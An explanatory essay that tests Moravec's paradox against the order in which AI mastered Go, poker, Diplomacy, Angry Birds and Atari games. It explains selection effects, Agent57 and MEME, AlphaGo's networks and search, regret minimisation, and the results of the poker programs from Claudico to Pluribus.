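Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and computers as a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half-century. This picture predicts little about the order in which computers would overtake people, because they had already done so at arithmetic and chess, and Moravec didn't rank the abilities on the peaks.

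In his more specific 1991 timetable, Moravec predicted that the first generation of robots would follow fixed programs (2000 to 2010), the second would learn from experience (2010 to 2020), and the third would simulate its surroundings before acting (2020 to 2030). To simulate its surroundings, he wrote, a robot would need knowledge that evolution has given us, such as how hard to throw a stone. An Angry Birds player needs similar knowledge. In 2016, the researchers expected programs to beat the best players by 2020, the start of the decade in which Moravec expected robots to have this kind of knowledge.

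### Minsky, Brooks and Pinker

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, reached a similar view by building a robot with Seymour Papert at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot used a mechanical hand and a television camera to stack children's blocks, and making it work took several years and hundreds of small programs. Even the rule against taking blocks from the tower being built, which people regard as common sense, turned out to be complicated. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky writes that many everyday problems proved much more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard.

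Minsky's explanation relies more on awareness than on evolution. Minsky argues that people notice simple processes that work badly more than complex ones that work well, so we can't trust our offhand judgments about which of our abilities are simple. This claim is more cautious than Moravec's. If our judgments are merely untrustworthy, a forecaster should ignore them, as under the no-signal reading, and has no reason to reverse them.

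In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky argued that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of our greatest thinkers. On this view, everyday talk and common sense are hard for machines, not just seeing and moving.

In his 1991 article "Intelligence without Representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could get around in the world and then added language and reasoning comparatively quickly. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once the ability to act in the world is in place. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect reasoning to be easy for a program like AlphaGo, which never had to get around in the world.

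The psychologist Steven Pinker stated this view most broadly in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that the lesson of AI research was that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard. His examples of problems that seem easy included recognising a face, walking across a room and answering a question. He expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts well before those of gardeners and cooks.

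Allen Newell, another founder of AI, doubted this view before the paradox had a name. The encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox* quotes him as calling it a "myth" in 1983 that reasoning was relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult.

### How well the view fits the four games

At first sight, the view fits these games well. People invented Go and hold'em recently, by evolutionary standards, and players think through them consciously, working out sequences of moves or estimating odds. In Angry Birds, people look at a tower and see roughly how it will fall. Players constantly ask themselves what would happen if the bottom block came out, which is the first example in a list Minsky (2005) gives in *Common Sense* of the kinds of thing a child might wonder while playing with blocks.

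The view can also be used to predict the order in which AI masters games. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, dates our perceptual and motor abilities back hundreds of millions of years and our social instincts back several million, whereas procedures like bookkeeping are at most ten thousand years old. If older abilities are harder for machines, AI should master Go and hold'em first, then Diplomacy, then Angry Birds. The best-known results came in that order. Cicero's result in Diplomacy came in 2022, and AI had still not mastered Angry Birds in 2023. A random ordering of the four games would have a 2 in 24 chance of matching the prediction. But this overstates the evidence, because anyone who sorts the games today by the age of the abilities they require already knows the results, and Cicero's milestone was a lower level of play than the ones for Go and hold'em.

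Moravec's paradox fits even less well when we consider what each game requires. Angry Birds takes almost no physical skill, so a defender of the paradox has to rely on the player's inherited sense of how things move. That is reasonable, since judging how hard to throw a stone doesn't depend on muscle, but it makes the failures of robot arms, some of the paradox's best evidence, largely irrelevant. Some levels also require deliberate planning, such as the one where the player has to waste the blue bird, and planning is supposed to be easy for machines.

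Go fits this view less neatly. Strong players can't fully explain their judgements, as Levy pointed out, and Moravec himself describes the mental steps behind good chess as "complex and hidden". Minsky suggests that experts turn their skills into automatic routines that leave few traces in memory, and tells of a fellow professor whose lecture went badly because he couldn't remember which concepts were hard. An expert's skill can therefore be nearly as unconscious as eyesight. In 2000 Moravec wrote that reasoning programs are superb at tasks people can consciously explain and unwieldy when applied to deeper processes. By that standard Go should have been hard for machines, and it was until programs learned to evaluate positions from examples.

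A defender of the view can separate how old an ability is from whether people are aware of how they use it. A Go expert's intuition is unconscious, but the expert built it in a decade or so of training, so a machine has much less to catch up with than it does with eyesight, which is far older. Moravec also allowed that huge searches and tables can sometimes replace intuition. His example is a 1963 geometry program that used arithmetic on coordinates to match the visual intuition of a human geometer of fair ability. This helps to explain Go, but it weakens the explanation of Angry Birds. If calculation can replace intuition in geometry, a good enough simulator could replace it in Angry Birds too, and the age of the human ability would hardly matter.

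The readings of the paradox have different implications for Diplomacy. Moravec ranked social interaction with hand-eye coordination among the abilities hardest for machines, so his full view implies that negotiation should be hard for them. The perception reading covers only perception and physical skill, so it doesn't imply this. The implication of the inverse reading depends on whether "hard" refers to talking, which most people find easy, or to winning against six opponents who are also talking. If it refers to winning, AI should have mastered Diplomacy early, but it mastered Go and hold'em first.

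Older board games are clearer evidence against the inverse reading. Most people find checkers easier than chess, so on the inverse reading machines should have mastered chess first. But Moravec reports that the program Chinook had consistently beaten the human checkers champion since 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Go, which many would call the hardest of the three, came last. Machines therefore mastered these games in roughly the order of how hard people find them, from easiest to hardest. This doesn't count against the perception reading, because none of the three games tests perception or physical skill.

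### Whether reasoning can do without the older abilities

AI as Normal Technology doubts Moravec's view that a machine can have abstract reasoning without other abilities. Human reasoning builds on what animal brains learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, as Moravec agrees, and perhaps nobody can learn "abstract" reasoning separately from those older skills. The programs Moravec had in mind, such as STRIPS, a 1970s planning system that worked out how to stack blocks, succeeded only in narrow settings with complete rules. Elsewhere, reasoning requires common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox themselves consider hard for machines. If so, reasoning in general isn't easy for machines.

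Moravec had answered part of this in 2000. He wrote that a clerk recognises written symbols the way our ancestors identified berries, and handles a pencil the way they handled a hunting stick. But the clerk uses only a tiny part of these abilities and has to suppress the rest, including attention that wanders to family worries or noise down the hall. Moravec thought clerical work is hard mostly because of this suppression. A machine has nothing to suppress, and a few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator add numbers better and faster than a human mind. People may well need their older abilities to reason, but it doesn't follow that machines do.

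This is convincing for addition, and Go and hold'em also have complete rules. Moravec didn't claim that it holds for all reasoning. He thought that creative work depends more on the deep processes than on explicit procedures, and he expected reasoning programs to keep falling short of full verbal common sense. So he and AI as Normal Technology disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that machines can reason well by themselves where the rules are complete, and both doubt that this carries over to open-ended problems. Of the four games, only Diplomacy has a large open-ended part, because its rules govern the orders but not the conversation. The objection therefore barely weakens Moravec's account of Go and hold'em. It is a much better reason not to predict, from success at Go, that machines will soon be good at law or science.

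### Whether people only remember the striking cases

The paradox may be popular partly because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A computer that beats a Go champion but can't beat a child at Angry Birds makes a good story. Noughts and crosses, which is easy for both people and programs, makes a dull one, and so does predicting share prices, which is hard for both. Anyone who forgets the dull cases will think that human and machine difficulty are opposites, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers' choice of what to work on is a separate problem, which could create the same impression even in someone who remembered every case.

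The eight game milestones of 2016 avoid the memory problem because they were written down before the results were known. By 2023, on the usual grading, AI had won at poker but could not learn Atari or an unfamiliar game as quickly as a beginner, as the inverse reading predicts. But it also hadn't beaten the best StarCraft II players or, with human-like training, the best Go players, and those milestones are as hard for people as any on the list. Eight milestones are too few to show much, but these don't show that what people find hard is easy for machines.

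The argument from memory is weaker against the perception reading, because its defenders can point to the amount of data perception involves instead of relying on memorable examples. A chess position fits into 32 bytes, half a byte for each square. Moravec notes that our eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to make sense of even small parts of it. Angry Birds falls in between, because a screenshot contains a lot of data but only a few objects.

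It may also be a mistake to put all tasks on one scale of difficulty. In 1991 Moravec estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Differences that large between kinds of task would outweigh the difference between an easy task and a hard one of the same kind. How hard people find a game could then be a fair guide to the order in which machines mastered checkers, chess and Go, but not to whether Angry Birds would come before or after them.

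## The view that the pattern comes from which tasks get noticed

In a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology on Moravec's paradox, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that people and machines would appear to have opposite strengths if researchers mostly talked about the tasks on which the two differ. This is a selection effect, a pattern that appears only because of how someone chose the sample.

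Narayanan writes that testing the paradox would require taking a sample of tasks, finding out how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. He says that nobody has done this, and he doubts that the usual examples are a fair sample. A task can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, which makes four combinations, and he thinks researchers find only two of them interesting.

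Noughts and crosses is easy for both people and AI, as is measuring how bright an image is. Programmers solve thousands of such tasks without drawing attention to them. Predicting hit songs and reading undeciphered ancient scripts are hard for both. Researchers have made almost no progress on these tasks, so they seldom discuss them. Narayanan counts football as easy for people and hard for AI, which makes it a good test of progress because people show that the skill is possible. He counts web search as hard for people and easy for AI, and companies invest a lot in it because it is useful.

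### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of the four combinations. Knowing that a task is hard for people then gives no hint of whether it is hard for machines, so the correlation is zero. Now suppose that researchers notice all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only 5 of the 25 that are easy for both and 5 of the 25 that are hard for both. They are left with 60 tasks. When half the tasks are hard for people and half are hard for machines, as here, the correlation is the share of tasks on which the two agree minus the share on which they differ:

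10/60 − 50/60 = −0.67

Anyone who studied only these 60 tasks would find a strong inverse relationship that doesn't exist among the original 100. The table shows the same calculation for two other starting points, under the same assumption that researchers overlook four in five of the tasks on which people and machines agree.

| Tasks on which people and machines agree | Tasks on which they differ | True correlation | Correlation among noticed tasks |
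|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | +0.40 | −0.36 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 30 | 70 | −0.40 | −0.84 |

The four-in-five figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But if the filter is that strong, the noticed tasks show an inverse pattern unless tasks that are similarly difficult for people and machines outnumber the others by at least five to one.

In the last row, the inverse reading is true, yet the noticed tasks look much as they do in the other rows. If the usual examples are a biased sample, they can't support the paradox, but the bias doesn't show that the paradox is false. Narayanan's argument therefore doesn't justify his conclusion that the paradox has no predictive power.

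Others had reached similar conclusions before him. An older forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, concludes that how hard a task is for humans has little or no correlation with how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, accepts at most a weak correlation. Neither piece measures the correlation.

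Go doesn't fit Narayanan's account very well. Before 2016 it was hard for both people and machines, yet many researchers worked on it. After AlphaGo it counted as hard for people and easy for machines. Researchers evidently work on tasks that are hard for both when they can see a way to make progress, and in games they usually can. So a list of well-known games probably leaves out fewer of these hard tasks than a list of tasks in general. It still leaves out many easy ones, since hardly anyone publishes a program for noughts and crosses.

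### Replies from readers and other researchers

Several readers of AI as Normal Technology answered that Narayanan had tested the wrong claim. One wrote that the paradox compares physical reality with abstractions, and that exabytes of data wouldn't fully describe a flower. On this view, the paradox is about kinds of ability, so it doesn't matter how many tasks are easy for both people and machines. This defends the perception reading well, but the examples used to support that reading can still be selective. People who list them tend to leave out measuring brightness, a simple act of perception that is easy for machines, and predicting share prices, an abstract problem that is hard for them.

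Another reader objected that Narayanan's "hard" covers at least three things: difficult to learn, slow and laborious, and unpleasant. Football isn't easy for most people because it takes a long time to learn, while searching the web is slow but easy for anyone who can read. If that is right, both of Narayanan's examples of interesting tasks are in the wrong group. A third reader thought Narayanan was overthinking the paradox, which was only ever an ironic remark about computers that can play chess but can't fill a dishwasher. If so, forecasters can't apply it to tasks that nobody has tried yet.

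One reply to the forum post suggests that difficulty for people and for machines may correlate almost perfectly within each kind of ability, even if the kinds differ enormously. *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand other people's minds, provides some evidence for this. Most of its tasks were about as hard for the models as for human experts. On some others, the experts nearly always agreed but the models did much worse, with average scores mostly between 30% and 80%. The models scored lowest on perception tasks, below 30%, even though the experts always agreed.

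Narayanan's statement that nobody has tested the paradox is also becoming dated. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) made part of it measurable by treating tasks on which people's performance varies widely as easier for AI. Later tests have compared difficulty directly. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72 between people and three AI models on five families of puzzles. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), computer tasks that people expected to be hard were usually hard for AI too. These positive correlations count against the inverse reading, at least for these tasks and models.

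### A list of games drawn at random

A fair test needs a list of games chosen before the results were known and without regard to which games machines were good at. It also needs a measure of how hard each game is for people that doesn't depend on how machines did. The Atari benchmark meets the first requirement fairly well but hardly meets the second.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues tested whether a single program could learn many different games on the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with a joystick and one button. Wikipedia listed 381 games for it. The team kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page, had a single-player mode, ran on their software, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They drew 50 of these at random for testing and used five other games to adjust their programs beforehand.

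The selection of games did not depend on what machines could do, which matters most for Narayanan's objection. The games were not a random sample of all tasks, because companies design games to be neither trivial nor impossible for people. But leaving out tasks that people find very easy or very hard tends to weaken a correlation, whether positive or negative, and shouldn't create a negative one where none exists.

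Later researchers settled on a slightly different list of 57 games. Grace (2020) writes in *Atari early* that 55 of them came from the original paper, but at most 54 could have, because Pitfall, Solaris and Surround weren't on the original list. So most of the benchmark came from the random draw, including Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing, but Pitfall and Solaris, two of the games hardest for AI, did not.

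The 2012 results already showed which games would cause trouble. Besides programs that learned from experience, Bellemare and colleagues tested a search method that used the console software as a simulator, saving the state of play and trying out different moves. It won every point in Pong and scored 100 in Boxing, where a beginner averaged −2. But it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, even though its simulator was perfect. The method searched at most 300 frames ahead, or five seconds of play, and a player can go much longer than that in those two games without earning a point.

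### The games that Agent57 mastered last

By 2019, the best programs beat the human score on 51 or 52 of the 57 games and often learned nothing on the rest. Agent57 was the first to beat it on all 57. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the program passed the human score on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of play, or about two and a half years at normal speed. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye took longer. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

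Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye are hard for programs like Agent57 because points are rare. Such a program starts by pressing buttons more or less at random and learns from whatever earns points. In these games it may need hundreds of correct actions to earn any, so at first it has nothing to learn from. Agent57 therefore also received a bonus for reaching situations it hadn't seen before, which kept it exploring before it had earned any points.

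Skiing and Solaris are hard because the reward comes late. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The program gets its score only at the bottom, and must then work out which of many earlier movements added to its time. Programs usually make this harder by discounting later rewards, multiplying their value by a number slightly below 1 for each step of delay. If the number is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value. If it is 0.9999, the reward counts for about 0.90.

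Agent57 trained 32 strategies at once, with different discounts and exploration bonuses, and learned which to use in each game. For Skiing it soon settled on a discount close to 1. An older program, R2D2, could also beat the human score at Skiing with a discount of 0.9999, but using that setting for every game made it unstable and worsened its results overall. So Skiing was hard partly because one program had to play all 57 games with the same settings.

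Which games were hard also varied from one program to another, so "hard for machines" is a rather loose idea. R2D2 got the best possible score in Surround, a game about trapping an opponent, while Never Give Up, the program from which DeepMind developed Agent57, did no better than random play. Never Give Up earned bonuses for reaching new situations. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that wandering around leads to such situations, whereas trapping the opponent sends the player back to the start.

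The Atari results don't fit well with the view that perception is hard for machines and planning is easy. Agent57 had to work from the screen in every game, so the need to see can't explain why a few games took so much longer than the rest. Bellemare and colleagues thought that Montezuma's Revenge required high-level planning, which should be the easy part on this view. A defender could fairly answer that an Atari screen, at 160 by 210 pixels, is very different from a real scene.

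### Whether people find those games hard

The human score came from a professional games tester, at least for 49 of the games. According to Grace, the tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound or pausing, and the average became the baseline. That baseline is respectable but far below the best human play, and Grace easily found higher scores online for a few games.

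In Skiing, random play scores −17,098 and the best possible score is −3,272. After two hours of practice, the tester averaged −4,337, which is 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score. So Skiing was easy for a person and the last game Agent57 mastered, as the inverse reading predicts.

But the milestone itself helps to produce this result. The better people play a game, the closer to perfect a program has to play to beat them. Programs will therefore tend to beat people later at games that people find easy, even if those games are no harder for machines to learn. The same applies to any milestone defined as beating people, including most of those in the 2016 survey. A better test would compare how long a program and a person each take to reach the same fraction of the best possible score, but for many Atari games nobody knows the best possible score.

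There is less evidence about how hard people find the games that rarely award points. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall aren't easy for beginners, who lose lives to badly timed jumps. But beginners know what ladders and keys are for, and they can see that they are making progress before they score. Bellemare and colleagues mention this sort of prior knowledge as an advantage people have over general learning programs. If these games are hard for people too, they count against the inverse reading, since they were also among the last that programs mastered. Only ratings from people who had never played the 57 games would settle how hard they are for people. Until someone collects those ratings, how often a game awards points is a much better guide to which games gave programs trouble than anything known about how hard people find them.

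### Programs since Agent57

DeepMind reached the same milestone with far less practice two years later. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor, MEME, that beat the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. On average, it needed 63 times fewer frames per game than Agent57, ranging from 9 times fewer on Road Runner to 721 times fewer on Skiing.

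That last figure implies that MEME passed the human score on Skiing after about 108 million frames, well before it had finished the other games. Skiing had come last in 2020 but no longer did, although neither the game nor the human score had changed. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye were among the last for both programs. Their difficulty seems to come more from the games themselves, while Skiing's seems to have come more from how Agent57 learned.

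This comparison is not fully independent, because Kapturowski and colleagues adjusted MEME's settings on eight games that included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris, so they had worked hardest on the games already known to be difficult. The 2012 proposal was to adjust a program on five training games and test it only once on the others. Another group's program, Go-Explore, also reached the human level across the benchmark, but it relied on a way of simplifying the screen that was highly specific to Atari.

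Even MEME practised roughly 900 times as long as the tester to master the whole set, and DeepMind trained it separately on each game. Some researchers instead limit programs to 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play, which is close to the tester's practice time. Kapturowski's team doubted that a program starting from scratch could learn anything meaningful about the hardest games in that time.

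### The survey's own list of games

Grace's team also fixed the list for the 2016 survey before the results were known, but they chose only milestones that AI hadn't reached, which ruled out every game already easy for machines, from noughts and crosses to chess. Some of their questions also focused on known weaknesses. In the Atari question, for example, they told respondents that it covered games like Frostbite, which "require planning to achieve sub-goals" and had given trouble to the leading program of the time.

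Three of the eight game milestones (Go with human-like training, novice-level Atari and the random game) also limit how much a program may practise. People learn from far less practice than programs do, so these milestones were likely to come late. Counting how many of the eight were still unmet in 2023 therefore exaggerates how badly machines do at what people find easy.

The selection is less of a problem for the order in which the milestones arrived, because nobody knew that order when the list was written. Leaving out the three milestones with limited practice barely changes the accuracy of the researchers' ranking. On Levermore's grading, the order is then known for seven pairs, and the researchers got 4.5 of them right, a concordance of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for all eight milestones.

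Go, hold'em, Diplomacy and Angry Birds make a worse sample than either list, because people started comparing them after some of the results were known. Angry Birds is famous among forecasters because humans stayed ahead of programs at it for longer than at Go. Othello is also easier to pick up than Go, but people rarely cite it, and programs beat its best players well before 2016. Selection can explain why the comparison with Angry Birds became popular, but not why programs still hadn't beaten the best Angry Birds players seven years after AlphaGo's victory.

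## The view that a game's structure sets the order: Go and poker

Go and hold'em differ from Angry Birds in structure. Both have exact rules, a fast simulator, a clear score and an opponent, so a program can practise against copies of itself for as long as computing power is available. On the structural view, AI masters games with these properties early, whether people find them easy or hard.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave a version of this view in his Nobel lecture. Hassabis (2024) listed three features of a problem that suits AI: a massive number of combinations to search, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He didn't list how hard people find the problem. A reader's comment on *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post about AlphaGo, goes further and argues that Go consists entirely of the games its rules allow, so a program with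 a bug-free simulator could in theory become as strong as anyone likes without any other source of information.

The argument is weak where it relies on "in theory". Programmers had exact Go simulators for decades, but their programs lost to good amateurs for most of that time.

### Why search alone failed at Go

The simplest way for a program to play a board game is to try every move, every reply and so on to the end, then work backwards to the best move. If a game of Go lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, the figures used in teaching notes from the University of Alberta, there are 250^150, or about 10^360, lines of play. Searching just six moves ahead means checking 250^6, or about 240 trillion, positions, which takes almost three days at a billion positions per second. In chess, with about 35 choices per move, the same search takes about two seconds.

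A program that looks only a few moves ahead must also judge the positions it reaches. Chess programs can get a fair idea by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and a group's worth depends on whether it will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, say Go had seemed the most challenging of the classic games for AI because of the size of the search and the difficulty of evaluating positions and moves.

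AlphaGo used a neural network for each problem. Its policy network suggested likely moves, so the program could ignore most of the 250 possible moves. DeepMind first trained this network on 30 million moves from human expert games, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%, according to Hassabis, quoted in RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. DeepMind then improved the network through self-play.

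The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. Training it on complete games went badly at first, because positions from the same game look alike and share a result, and the network could memorise games instead of learning to evaluate positions. As *Planning in LLMs* describes, the team therefore generated 30 million different positions and had the program play each one out against itself.

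A tree search combines the two networks. The program follows a line of play from the current position, choosing moves that the policy network rates highly, that have led to good results so far or that have rarely been explored. It evaluates the position at the end of the line, uses the result to update its estimate of every move along the way, and starts again. After many thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has explored most.

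In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games but lost two of five faster ones. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in 2017, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta.

Later in 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games and the hand-written rules of thumb. *Truth from Zero* (2017) reports that the program's only inputs were the rules and some symmetries of the board (rotating the board doesn't change a position's value). It started with random moves and learned entirely from self-play. Within a day it was beating a version trained on human games, even though that version was better at predicting human experts' moves. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi in the same way.

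AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for the structural view. Levy had objected that strong players can't explain their judgements, and AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from examples of them. AlphaGo Zero learned without those examples, but it needed a great deal of computing. An online analysis, *AlphaGo Zero*, estimates that DeepMind ran about 2,000 of Google's specialised chips at once to generate the practice games. Go had offered exact rules and unlimited practice since the first Go programs, but nobody could make full use of them until researchers had both the chips and a way to train the networks.

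### Why looking ahead fails in poker

Two-player no-limit hold'em is about as large as Go. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives it more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^170 in Go. But AlphaGo's method doesn't work on it unchanged. A Go position has the same value however the players reached it, whereas the value of a poker hand depends on what the opponent believes about it, and those beliefs depend on how the player bets with other hands.

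If a poker player makes a particular bet only with the best possible hand, a good opponent will always fold, and she will win very little. She must sometimes make the same bet with weak hands, so that the opponent can't safely fold every time. The bet's value therefore depends on how often she makes it.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) use rock-paper-scissors to show why this makes ordinary search fail. One player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. Suppose this player is a program that looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Each of the program's options then wins, loses and draws equally often, so each has a value of zero. The program wrongly treats these values as fixed, so it has no reason to avoid playing rock every time. An opponent who notices this will switch to paper and win every round.

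### Equilibrium and regret

Poker programs get around this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. In any two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns at any position that has an advantage. The strategy isn't designed to exploit weak opponents, but in a complicated game like poker, opponents make so many mistakes that avoiding one's own is usually enough to win.

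Regret minimisation is a way of finding an equilibrium through self-play. A player's regret for an action is how much more they would have won in total so far by always choosing that action instead of playing as they did. Under a simple rule called regret matching, the player chooses only among actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among all actions with equal probability.

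In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In round 1 every regret is 0, so the player chooses each option with probability 1/3. If the opponent plays rock, then rock would have scored 0, paper 1 and scissors −1, and the player's strategy scores 0 on average. The player updates each action's regret by adding what that action would have scored and subtracting the strategy's average score. Paper now has a regret of 1 and no other regret is positive, so the player chooses paper with probability 1 in round 2. If the opponent then plays scissors, the player's strategy scores −1, so the regret for rock rises by 1 − (−1) = 2, the regret for scissors rises by 0 − (−1) = 1, and the regret for paper doesn't change.

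| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score against rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Regret after round 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score against scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Regret after round 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability in round 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The strategy for round 3 is still bad, because an opponent who knew it would play paper. The strategy keeps changing sharply from round to round, but if both players follow the rule for long enough, each player's average strategy over all rounds gets arbitrarily close to playing each option a third of the time.

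Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this idea at every decision point in a larger game. After each practice hand, the program calculates what it would have earned from the actions it didn't take. It plays every seat, so it can compute how each player would have responded. A person at a poker table can't do this, since opponents rarely show the cards they folded. The method therefore relies on exact rules, a fast simulator and unlimited self-play, which are the properties central to the structural view.

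### From Claudico to Pluribus

Poker players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider a win rate of 5 sizable. A player who folded every hand against a single opponent would lose 75.

Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Claudico, one of a generation of programs that worked out a strategy before play began. Two-player no-limit hold'em, with some 10^160 situations, was too big for that, so these programs treated similar hands and similar bets as identical, which cut the number to about 10^14. *Claudico* (NIPS, 2015) reports that preparing the program took more than a million core hours (hours of work by a single processor core). Claudico lost 732,713 chips over its 80,000 hands, according to *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice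 and Watts, 2015). *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) gives the big blind as 100 chips, so Claudico lost about 9 big blinds per 100 hands.

A professional would be delighted to win at that rate, so the "statistical tie" Carnegie Mellon declared reflects the luck in poker more than how close the players were in skill. Moravčík and colleagues, who were building a rival program, preferred a poker website's description of the result as a "huge margin of victory".

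Their own program, DeepStack, works out a new plan for the next part of the hand each time it has to act, instead of preparing a complete strategy in advance. It keeps track of how likely it would be to hold each possible pair of cards, given how it has played so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each pair. Early in the hand, it looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that. The network is similar to AlphaGo's value network, except that its input includes what each player might be holding and its output is a value for every possible hand. With only a few bet sizes to consider, DeepStack could finish each calculation in under five seconds on one gaming graphics card. Most of the computing went into training. Solving ten million random situations for one of its networks took more than 175 core years, or about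 1.5 million core hours.

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack online. After Moravčík and colleagues corrected for most of the luck, DeepStack's winnings came to 49 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 4. That is a large win, but the opposition may not have been very strong. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and only the top three received prizes. Against the best of the 11, DeepStack's lead was too small to be statistically significant. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, object that these professionals didn't specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the leading earlier programs.

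Brown and Sandholm were defending their own claim to be first, with Libratus. Like Claudico, Libratus starts with a strategy prepared in advance, which they call a blueprint. From the third betting round on, and sometimes earlier, it replaces the blueprint with a more detailed plan that it calculates during the hand. This is hard because the best way to play one part of a game with hidden information can depend on how the player would have acted in other parts. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes techniques for making a new plan fit the rest of the strategy. Libratus's version assumes an opponent who can either play against the new plan or take a payoff equal to what their cards were worth under the old one. The new plan therefore has to be about as strong as the old one against every hand the opponent might hold.

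These calculations made a large difference. Against Baby Tartanian8, the best program of 2016, Libratus's blueprint alone lost by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 1.5. The full program won by 6.3, with a margin of 2.8.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of the two-player game against four specialists, including Jason Les and Dong Kim, who had played Claudico. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that it won 1,766,250 chips. This was 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Libratus beat each of the four. Each night it improved its responses to the bet sizes the professionals had used most, so their attempts to find its weaknesses helped it fix them. Libratus used about 25 million core hours of computing, including the work done during the match, according to Communications of the ACM.

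Pluribus played the six-player game, where the theory guarantees much less. Even if each player independently works out an equilibrium strategy, the combination may not be an equilibrium, so such a strategy no longer protects a player from losing. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat professionals in practice, without a guarantee. Pluribus also searches only a limited distance ahead. At the end of each line of play, the search lets every player choose among four ways to continue: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. If Pluribus's plan is too predictable, one of these continuations will beat it, just as switching to paper beats someone who always plays rock.

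Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the computers would have cost about $144. In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus.

| Program and opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% margin of error | Core hours |
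|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico against four specialists, 2015 | 80,000 | −9 | about 10 | Over 1 million |
| DeepStack against 33 professionals, 2016 | 44,852 | 48.6 | 4.0 | Over 1.5 million |
| Libratus against four specialists, 2017 | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 8 | About 25 million |
| Pluribus against five professionals at a time, 2019 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 12,400 |
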